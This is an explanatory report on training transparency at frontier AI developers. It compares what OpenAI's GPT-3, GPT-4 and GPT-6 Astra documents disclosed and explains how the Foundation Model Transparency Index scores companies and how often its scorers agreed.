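# Measuring how open frontier AI developers are about training their models

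## What there is to disclose about training, and how disclosure is audited

Training transparency is how much an AI developer discloses about how it built a model: the data and computing power it used, the model's internal design, and how it shaped the model's behaviour afterwards. The models at issue are foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these large models on broad data, and they or others then adapt them to many uses. Developers differ widely in how much they publish, and researchers have quantified the differences since 2023. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a score out of 100 that researchers at Stanford and other universities published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) covers only what companies share about their practices. It excludes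 another meaning of "transparency" in AI research, the effort to explain why a model gives a particular answer.

### The steps of training

The companies with the strongest models publish only fragments of their methods, so the worked example here is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It describes six models, and the team also released their data, code and hundreds of intermediate versions. None of the six matches the best commercial models of late 2026, but their training followed the usual broad sequence of steps.

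A developer starts by gathering data. It can take existing public datasets, crawl the web, reuse records from its own products, license material, pay people to write or label new material, or generate it with other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer could publish about these methods: the five largest sources for each, the terms on which it pays licensors, the pay and location of its annotators, the name of its crawler and how website owners can refuse it. The developer then removes duplicates and filters out text it considers poor, private or unsafe. It could publish how and why it took each of these steps, along with the size of the remaining data and the shares of different languages and subjects. Size is usually counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. The K2 Team's pipelines produced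 about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the team published the pipelines too, which it describes as the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of this text, and its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) change slightly with each round of predictions. Developers can disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, the number of tokens, the hardware, the duration, the energy used and the total computation, which they count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in this case about 23.6 billion parameters. It was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, using servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each.

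These figures are enough for a rough estimate of compute. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, so that

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For this model the rule gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It undercounts, because it ignores the extra work of relating distant tokens to one another and any work that the developer threw away. The K2 Team rolled the pretraining run back to an earlier saved version 40 times after trouble, and the deepest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or some 140 billion tokens of training. Experiments before the main run cost more still. Wan and colleagues therefore count the compute of the final run and the compute of the whole project as separate facts. The cost in money depends in the same way on whether it includes staff, data and failed attempts.

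Many developers now add a stage of training on longer and more carefully chosen documents. The K2 Team calls this mid-training and used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it, raising the length of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a similar stage of 0.9 trillion tokens but counts it as part of pretraining, which totals about 12 trillion. A figure for "pretraining tokens" can therefore cover different stages of training at different developers. Upstage also began by copying compatible weights from its previous model, so the 12 trillion excludes any training those weights had already received.

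Everything after this is post-training, where recipes differ most. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. The developer could say how many examples it used and who or what wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Here the developer could disclose the tasks, the amount of training and, most importantly, the reward design, meaning whether a person, a fixed rule or another model does the scoring, and what earns a high score. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five experts, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining what the model cannot answer. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens.

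The chipmaker AMD went in nearly the opposite order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, and finally distillation from several teachers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or predictions of another. The fact to disclose is which models were the teachers, since a model can inherit abilities and faults from a system that a different company built. Wan and colleagues ask about this under "model dependencies", which they group with the properties of the finished model rather than with the upstream indicators, their 34 questions about what goes into it. A company's upstream score therefore does not show whether it has named its teachers.

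### Where the facts appear

A developer may describe a model in a research paper, which can go through peer review, or in a technical report, which usually does not. Technical reports have no set length or contents, and a developer can choose not to publish one. One such report, *K2-Horizon*, is more than 130 pages long. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025, and Google released its report and model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

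Cards are shorter and follow a template. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) traces the main formats to a few years of academic work. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, and Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, and Arnold and colleagues proposed FactSheets, which document a whole AI product.

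McMillan-Major and colleagues also designed the dataset card for Hugging Face, a site where many developers share models and data. The card has sections on what the dataset contains, why and how it was made, what personal information it includes, and what could go wrong in using it. The template is filled with the placeholder "More Information Needed" to prompt people to add the details. Whoever fills in the card may not have made the dataset and may not have the answers, so a dataset can have a card and still lack documentation.

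Model cards were meant mainly to record how well a model performs and what it is for, with headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found that all ten cards they examined gave some account of training or evaluation, but few said anything about security or the privacy of people in the data.

The leading companies increasingly rely on system cards, long documents released with a model that deal mostly with safety tests and safeguards and cover training only briefly. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data generated inside the company. Anthropic does not give the amount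 of data from any of these sources.

### Public information, regulators and open weights

A disclosure is public only if anyone can read it. Bommasani and colleagues scored companies using only public information so that others could reproduce the results.

A developer may tell a regulator much more than it tells the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the compute and energy used in training, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They only have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. A company can therefore comply with the law and give officials its FLOP count but still earn no point for compute in a public index.

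Releasing a model's weights is different from disclosing how it was trained. Anyone can download open weights, count the parameters, run the model and modify it, but the download does not include the list of data sources, the reward design or the cost of training. AMD's report notes that most comparable open releases leave their pretraining data and full recipes undisclosed or only partly documented.

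In the 2025 index, Google and Anthropic both gave reasons for withholding information. In the *Google Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Google argued that details of its datasets would help attackers to poison or reconstruct them, and that FLOP counts combined with parameter counts would give competitors an idea of its approach. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives "competitive advantages and intellectual property" as the reason for most gaps on data and compute. Neither company's answers about training inputs mention copyright suits, though Anthropic settled one, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion in 2025. Google's point about compute has some merit, because a rival who knows the FLOP and the active parameters can use the rule of thumb above to work out the number of tokens. The security argument explains fewer of the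 omissions, and Google gave no reason for withholding the size of its data or the mix of languages.

### Indexes and document audits

To compare developers across so many facts, researchers use a composite index, which breaks a broad idea into indicators that someone can measure and combines them into one score. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index does this for countries, with life expectancy, schooling and income per head. Its compilers first put each on a scale from 0 to 1:

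I = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

A life expectancy of 72.5 years, on a scale from 20 to 85, becomes 0.81. The index uses the logarithm of income, so an extra thousand dollars counts for more in a poor country. The final score is the geometric mean of the three values, which is the cube root of their product. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group, runs an index closer in subject, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on what they publish about their users' privacy and freedom of expression. Bommasani and colleagues name both indexes as models for their own.

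The Foundation Model Transparency Index adds up 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, so a company can make up for disclosing little in one area by disclosing more in another. The 2025 edition has 34 upstream indicators, so a company that disclosed nothing about its data, compute or methods could in principle still score 66. In the Human Development Index, by contrast, a zero on one component would make the whole score zero. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that indexes can be reductive and subjective, because someone has to choose the indicators, their weights and the standard for each, and that companies can learn to collect points without sharing much of value.

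For the 2025 edition of the index, seven companies, including Google, submitted reports on themselves, and the index's researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Scorers check each answer in these reports against a written standard and give no points for partial answers. Google named the type of chip it used to train Gemini 2.5 and said it had used several pods of 8,960 chips each, but it received no point for hardware because it did not say how many pods.

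Outsiders can run the same kind of audit from documents alone. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 pretraining indicators from the 2025 set to 41 releases from 17 model families, all with downloadable weights. They read the technical report first, then official model cards, code repositories and dataset documentation, and ignored third-party sources. The evidence had to concern pretraining specifically. Information about an earlier model counted for a later one only if the developer said it still applied. For each indicator, they recorded the evidence, its source, their reasoning and a score of one or zero.

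A zero under these rules means that the documents fell short of the standard, though the developer may still have followed the practice. Several reports gave chip hours or a compute budget without enough detail on the method or the stage of training, and only two of the 41 releases earned the point for the compute of the final run. A one means that the developer made a specific enough statement. Islam and Zaman did not inspect any training data or try to reproduce a model, so their scores cannot show whether such statements are true.

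They used a language model, GPT-5.6, to extract evidence and propose scores. One author checked every indicator against the sources, and the other then reviewed all the entries. Because the second check started from the existing records, they did not calculate an agreement rate, which is the share of scores on which two people working independently give the same answer.

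## What technical reports disclosed, from GPT-3 to today's models

In May 2020 OpenAI published the size of its largest language model, GPT-3, along with the mix of text it was trained on and the total compute used. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, described the training data in a single sentence. OpenAI stopped publishing most of the details it had given for GPT-3 all at once, in the GPT-4 report of March 2023. A few have since returned in a vaguer form, largely through a document that European law requires.

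The table compares four documents on nine facts about pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) is the research paper that presented GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) followed almost three years later. The other two documents cover GPT-6 Astra's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on data and training, and the company published the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the EU's AI Act.

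| Fact | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) | Astra system card, training section (2026) | Astra EU summary (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Disclosed: 175 billion | Not | Not | Not |
| Architecture | Disclosed: layers, width and other settings | Partly: a Transformer | Not | Not |
| Training tokens | Disclosed: 300 billion | Not | Not | Partly: more than 10 trillion of text |
| Data sources | Disclosed, except the contents of two book collections | Partly: public and licensed data | Not | Partly: Common Crawl, plus broad categories |
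| Data mixture | Disclosed: share of each dataset | Not | Not | Not |
| Training compute | Disclosed: 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Not | Not | Not |
| Hardware | Partly: type of chip, no number | Not | Not | Not |
| Duration | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| Cost | Not | Not | Not | Not |

### GPT-3: enough detail to check the sums

GPT-3 is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and published the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for each. The largest has 96 layers and can process 2,048 tokens at a time.

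Their account of the data is detailed enough to imitate. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019. To weed out poor pages, the team trained a simple classifier to tell raw Common Crawl text from collections it considered good, such as Wikipedia and books. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether the page stayed. With the settings in the paper's appendix, the chance of keeping a page works out as

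P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

The filter always kept pages with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was about 42% at a score of 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and about 0.2% at 0. The team let a few low-scoring pages through because it wanted some documents unlike those in its reference collections. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

OpenAI's later reports have no equivalent of the GPT-3 paper's data mixture table. The five datasets in the table held 499 billion tokens, and the model trained on 300 billion tokens, including repeats. The table also shows how much each source contributed to training, which a total token count would not. The team drew more often from the sources it thought better, so Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training mix, while the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

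One row of that table is inconsistent. WebText2, a set of web pages that OpenAI collected by scraping links, has 19 billion tokens and makes up 22% of the mix. That share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes through the dataset, but the table gives 2.9, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The discrepancy is minor, but people outside OpenAI could find it only because the numbers were published.

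Brown and colleagues also showed how they calculated their compute figure, which explains the 6 in the usual rule of thumb. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. Multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models they looked at. The published figure was therefore calculated rather than measured, and anyone who knew the parameter and token counts could have produced it.

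Even "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, describes Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora", though together they supplied 16% of the training mix. It names the chip, the V100, and says that Microsoft provided the cluster, but does not give the number of chips, the training time or the cost. It does, however, report a mistake. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data so that the model could not simply remember the answers, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

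### GPT-4: most of the facts go at once

OpenAI explained the change in one sentence of the GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset construction and training method. It did disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer, that the training data included both public and third-party licensed material, and that it then fine-tuned the model with human feedback.

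The competitive reason is much the same as the one Google gave in the 2025 index. The safety reason is harder to assess, because OpenAI did not explain how details such as the type of chip would help anyone do harm. It acknowledged the "scientific value of further transparency" and said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on the trade-off. Sharing details privately can help those advisers, but it does not add to the public record.

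The report does contain a section on compute, and it shows how a developer can publish a real scientific result and still withhold the underlying quantity. OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, before the run had finished. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. But the graph measures compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. If G is the true total and x = C/G, then aCᵇ is the same as (aGᵇ)xᵇ, and the graph looks identical whatever G is. A reader learns that OpenAI's forecasting works and how much smaller the test models were, but cannot work out the size of the run.

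The GPT-4 report contains almost nothing about the dataset except a few specific facts in notes on the test results. OpenAI mentioned that it had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. It also found that it had accidentally included portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, in the training data, and it dropped those results. The test scores would have been misleading without these disclosures, which is probably why OpenAI made them.

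### GPT-6 Astra: facts in scattered places

The section on data and training in Astra's system card is three paragraphs long. In the first, OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second explains in general terms how OpenAI's reasoning models learn to think before they answer, and the third is a note about comparing test scores. In the safety overview, OpenAI attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data, but the training section does not describe that composition.

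The safety results in the same card are far more exact. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material such as web pages), up from 96.23%, and that it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misbehaviour. It has also kept correcting the card since publication, for example by revising a set of health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

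The EU summary has more detail about the data. It is a standard form of tick boxes and short answers, which OpenAI dated the day before the model's release. OpenAI ticked the highest band for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It stated that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, and its own web crawler, GPTBot. It also named three of its models that had generated synthetic training data, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and said it had used data from people's use of its other products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's disclosure about data has improved since 2023, when it described GPT-4's pretraining data only as public and licensed.

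Much of the form is still vague. The top band for text has no ceiling, so the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens and Upstage's 12 trillion would go in the same box, and the answer does not distinguish one of the world's strongest models from a university's. The band also describes the size of the dataset, which can differ from the number of tokens a model processes in training. GPT-3's dataset had 499 billion tokens, but the model was trained on 300 billion. In the space for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Asked whether it had licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" and referred to "broad partnerships".

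OpenAI says it crawled the web from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company did not exist until 2015. Either the earliest material came from someone else's crawl or the dates refer to something other than collection. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy in the form.

Neither document mentions hardware. OpenAI told journalists that Astra was its largest training run ever and had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computation, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, identified them in a social media post as Grace Blackwell chips. Details released this way are easily misreported. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* gave the figure as 100,000 server racks, each of which would hold 72 GPUs, although it also quotes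 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, giving it as a number of GPUs.

The number of chips does not reveal the compute either. An estimate from hardware has the form

C = n × r × t,

where n is the number of chips, r the useful operations each performs per second and t the length of the run in seconds. Suppose that each of 100,000 chips managed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is a round number for illustration and not a figure from OpenAI. A run of 30 days would then come to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a run of 90 days to 7.8 × 10²⁶. The same cluster would get through GPT-3's entire training in under an hour. Without the duration, a reader can tell that Astra's run was enormous and not much more.

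### Google and Anthropic: the same sentences again

Google publishes many more documents than OpenAI did in 2020, but a new document does not always contain new information. In its model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described the pretraining data as a "large-scale, diverse collection" of public web documents, code, images, audio and video. About a year later it released Gemma 4, a family of smaller models with open weights. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its EU form for Gemma 4, repeats the model card's sentence without a parenthesis about programming languages, so the two descriptions do not show how the models' data differ.

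Google filled in the same EU form as OpenAI but disclosed less. In the space for large public datasets, Google named none and wrote that its datasets cover sectors such as education, government, law and research. It described the crawled websites in much the same words. It did disclose that the Gemini 3 models had generated synthetic data for Gemma 4, and that it trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. Both companies have therefore published a minimum of information about their data because the law requires it, but the form lets each decide how specific to be.

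Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for architecture, training data and data processing. The earlier card identifies the hardware as Google's own TPU chips and explains in general terms why such chips suit the work. Referring to an earlier card is reasonable if the newer model shares its predecessor's data, but it makes the number of cards a poor measure of openness. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists 28 cards for Gemini models alone, 16 of them dated 2026.

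Google has said that its Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixtures of experts, while OpenAI did not say whether GPT-4 was one. This helps explain how the Gemini models work, but readers can't use it to estimate compute because Google has not disclosed the number of active parameters.

Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3, now runs Anthropic, whose descriptions of training data are as general as its competitors'. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It had used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, but its model card gives parameter counts, approximate token counts, GPU hours and a description of the data sources. The other three companies publish less than this about their recent flagship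 models.

### What survived: cutoffs and categories

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still publish broad categories of training data and some indication of how recent it is. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a date for each model, from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Customers need this date because a model may have no information about later events, and competitors learn little from it. A table showing the proportion of each type of data would tell competitors much more and is less necessary for customers, which may be why none of these companies still publishes one.

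The cutoff date is less precise than it looks. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card states that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, in line with the Gemini 3 family. This may be because Google added newer material to an older base, though the card does not confirm it. The EU form for Astra also gives more than one date, with web crawling ending in about May 2026 and some other data arriving as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. Brown and colleagues gave no single cutoff for GPT-3, but their list of Common Crawl snapshots showed which years most of the text came from.

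A shared cutoff does not prove that two models were trained on the same data. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They might share a dataset, or Anthropic might have stopped collecting data for three different datasets in the same month.

### Whether the documents got longer

OpenAI's accounts of training have shrunk since GPT-3, but it is doubtful that its documents have grown. The text of Astra's system card comes to about 248,000 characters without its tables, compared with about 297,000 for the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI mostly changed how it uses the space. The GPT-3 paper runs to more than 60 pages. About four cover the model, the data and the training process, further appendices cover filtering and compute, and around five pages cover misuse, bias and energy use.

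By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page headed "Model Training", placed among the safety measures, and about ten pages assessing whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, since this is a safety report and Google lists a separate model card for the same model. Still, it shows what the company now puts its effort into documenting.

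Safety material has grown partly because the products have changed. GPT-3 could write a passable news article. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains on its opening page that the company sells its strongest model in two versions with different safeguards, and customers would struggle to choose between them without a description of those safeguards. The companies could have added this material and kept the facts about training, which for GPT-3 fitted into a few tables.

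Safety reporting has also grown unevenly. When Google published its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, Kahn and Nolan quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome" (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Three OpenAI models are too few to establish a trend for the whole industry, and some developers have moved toward more disclosure. The K2 Team's account of its 40 rollbacks in 2026 is more detailed than anything in the GPT-3 paper. But such detail is rare even among developers who give their models away. Only two of the releases in Islam and Zaman's audit earned the point for disclosing final-run compute, which OpenAI had published for all eight versions of GPT-3.

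## The 2023 index: turning 100 questions into a score

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI published its report on GPT-4, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton released the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They scored ten companies, which averaged 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest, with 54, and Amazon lowest, with 12.

The team later rewrote many of the questions and changed how it gathered evidence, but it kept the total of 100 equal points. Its 2023 choices still largely determine what a score means and whether a gap of two or three points is meaningful.

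### The questions and the standard for a point

Bommasani and colleagues drew their indicators from research on documenting AI and from public debate about AI and older technologies such as social media. The 32 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model: data, the people who produce and label it, computing power and methods. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. The remaining 35 cover its release and use. The team also sorted the indicators into 23 smaller topics.

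Each indicator has a question and notes on what earns the point. Three of the upstream ones are:

- Data size: For the training data, "is the data size disclosed?" The developer has to give the amount in a suitable unit for each type of data, to one significant figure. "4 trillion tokens" is enough.
- Data sources: For all the training data, "are the data sources disclosed?" The developer has to break the data down into sources that a reader can recognise, such as named websites, databases or suppliers.
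- Compute usage: "Is the compute required for building the model disclosed?" The developer has to give a total, normally in FLOP, to one significant figure. It must be clear whether the total covers a single run or also includes experiments and other models.

Only Hugging Face earned the point for data sources. OpenAI did not, because it had described GPT-4's data only as public and licensed, and under the notes, very similar phrases such as "sourced from the Internet" and "licensed sources" do not count.

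No company earned the point for compute in 2023. The team released a second edition with the same indicators in May 2024. For that edition, the Israeli language model developer AI21 Labs gave a precise enough figure, which Wan and colleagues report as 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, would probably have passed too, but the team was scoring GPT-4.

Developers earn points for disclosure, not good conduct. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour gets the point, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it gets nothing. A developer can also earn points by stating that it does not do something, for example that it offers its data workers no protections. For some indicators, it could earn the point by explaining why it would not disclose the information, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing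 The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Bommasani and colleagues list such explanations among the ways a company could game the index.

### Ten companies, one model each

The team chose influential, established companies that it could score again in later years and that differed in how they released their models. It scored each company on one flagship model, the one the team judged most prominent or most capable. These included GPT-4 for OpenAI, Llama 2 for Meta, and BLOOMZ for Hugging Face. BLOOMZ is a language model from BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face started and led.

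Seven of the ten companies were based in the United States, and eight of the ten flagship models took in text and produced text. Bommasani and colleagues considered some East Asian developers important enough to include, but these had often published too little for the team to attempt a score. The average of 37 therefore leaves out some of the least open developers, and the industry-wide average would probably have been lower.

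### From a web search to a final score

For each company, the researchers began with a set of core documents, such as the technical report, the model card and the terms of use. They then searched the company's website through Google, using fixed keywords for each indicator. For GPT-4's energy use, for example, they searched OpenAI's site for "gpt-4 energy" and read the first ten results. They used private browser windows so that their search history would not affect the results, and they saved archived copies of the evidence. They stopped searching on an indicator once they found one piece of evidence that settled it. They counted only what was public on 15 September 2023.

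A zero could therefore mean that a company had published the information somewhere the team did not find it. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, told Stanford HAI that if such a thorough search found nothing, the company had not been transparent on that point. That is reasonable for an index of public information, but it means the score partly depends on how well a company organises what it publishes. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025), acknowledges that companies with more lawyers and documentation staff are likely to do better. Staff numbers did not decide the ranking, though, since Amazon came last.

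Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 1,000 pairs of scores. Each researcher recorded a one or a zero, the source, and a written justification. Where they disagreed, they discussed the evidence until they settled on a score.

The team then sent the results to each company's leaders and gave them two weeks to object. Companies could cite only information that had been public on the cutoff date. All ten replied, and eight of them contested a total of 70 scores, for a net gain of ten points. The team published its final scores and justifications but promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders can check the evidence for a score but can't see how a company argued against it.

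### What the ten companies disclosed

The table shows how many points each company earned in each of the three domains. "Open" here means only that anyone could download the model's weights.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Open | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Open | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
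| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Closed | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | Closed | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Closed | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Closed | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

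The companies disclosed least about training. On average they earned 22.5% of the upstream points, compared with 43% for the model and 45% for its release and use. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon earned no upstream points.

The three open developers averaged 53% of the upstream points and the seven closed ones 9%. The three zeros account for only part of this gap, because the other four closed companies still averaged just 16%. The open developers had a lead on every upstream topic:

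| Upstream topic | Questions | Open developers' share of points | Closed developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 47% | 9% |
| Data labour | 7 | 43% | 6% |
| Data access | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Compute | 7 | 43% | 6% |
| Methods | 4 | 92% | 29% |
| Data mitigations (privacy and copyright) | 2 | 67% | 7% |

Three companies are too few to prove a rule about open developers, and Bommasani and colleagues warn against reading the result that way. The three also differed a good deal from one another. Hugging Face earned six of the nine points the three companies received for data labour, largely because BLOOMZ relied on volunteers and the project documented their work. Meta and Stability AI together earned eight of the nine points the three received for compute.

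Open developers averaged 49% of the downstream points and closed developers 43%, although closed developers might have been expected to disclose more about how people use their models, since they run the services themselves. No company published figures on the countries or industries in which people used its model. Companies also often left out basic facts about the models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), every company disclosed the kinds of input its model took and output it gave, but only two disclosed the model's size.

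At least one company met the standard on 82 of the 100 indicators, and more than one did on 71. A company that matched the best disclosure on every indicator would therefore have scored 82, far above Meta's 54. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that most of these disclosures are feasible and unlikely to seriously harm a business, since competitors already make them.

For training, this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Of the 32 upstream indicators, 26 were met by at least one company, but only 13 of those were met by any closed company. The other 13, including those on data sources, training time and the amount of hardware, were met only by developers that gave their weights away. That doesn't prove that a company selling access to a closed model could disclose the same facts without any disadvantage.

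The paper also contains a small error about the six upstream indicators that nobody met. The text lists steps to deal with copyrighted data as one of the six, but the score table gives Hugging Face that point, and the company's upstream total of 21 is correct only if the point counts. The sixth unmet indicator was whether the training data included personal information.

### How often the scorers agreed

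In 2023 the two scorers gave the same answer 85.2% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually because one had missed a document or they had read the standard differently.

That percentage sounds better than it is, because two people who only guess will often give the same answer. Suppose that each scorer awards points at random to a share p of the indicators. They will both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)², so they will agree by chance at a rate of

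E = p² + (1 − p)².

With p = 0.37, the average score in 2023, E is about 53%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two scorers, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the agreement rate. A kappa of 0 means that the scorers did no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agreed.

The table applies this to all three editions. It assumes that each scorer awarded points at the same rate as in the final results.

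| Edition | Agreement rate | Average score | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85.2% | 37 | 53.4% | 0.68 |
| 2024 | 85.3% | 58 | 51.3% | 0.70 |
| 2025 | 89.4% (138 disagreements in 1,300) | 40.69 | 51.7% | 0.78 |

For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67, which they describe as substantial agreement. They presumably calculated it from the two scorers' original answers. The formula would also give 0.67 if the scorers had initially awarded points on about 35% of the indicators instead of 37%, so the estimate is close.

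In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, so the scorers no longer had to search for most of the evidence and should have missed less of it. Kappa hardly changed, which suggests that the scorers had disagreed mostly about what the standards meant. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and gave each one an example of a satisfactory answer, and agreement rose. The clearer standards probably helped, though the companies and their answers had also changed.

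These rates also give a rough idea of how much a small lead means. In 2023 the scorers disagreed on about 15 indicators per company. If they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, a company's total would typically have moved by about two points in either direction, and the gap between two companies by almost three. They discussed the evidence instead, so the true margin of error from these disagreements is probably smaller. Still, Meta's one-point lead over Hugging Face and OpenAI's over Stability AI are too small to read much into. Meta's 14-point lead over Google is too large for this kind of error to explain.

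High agreement on an answer doesn't show that the question was a good one. Two people can agree perfectly on whether a company published its terms of service, but all ten companies had, so the question didn't help rank them. All ten met seven of the 100 indicators and none met another 18, so only the other 75 affected the ranking.

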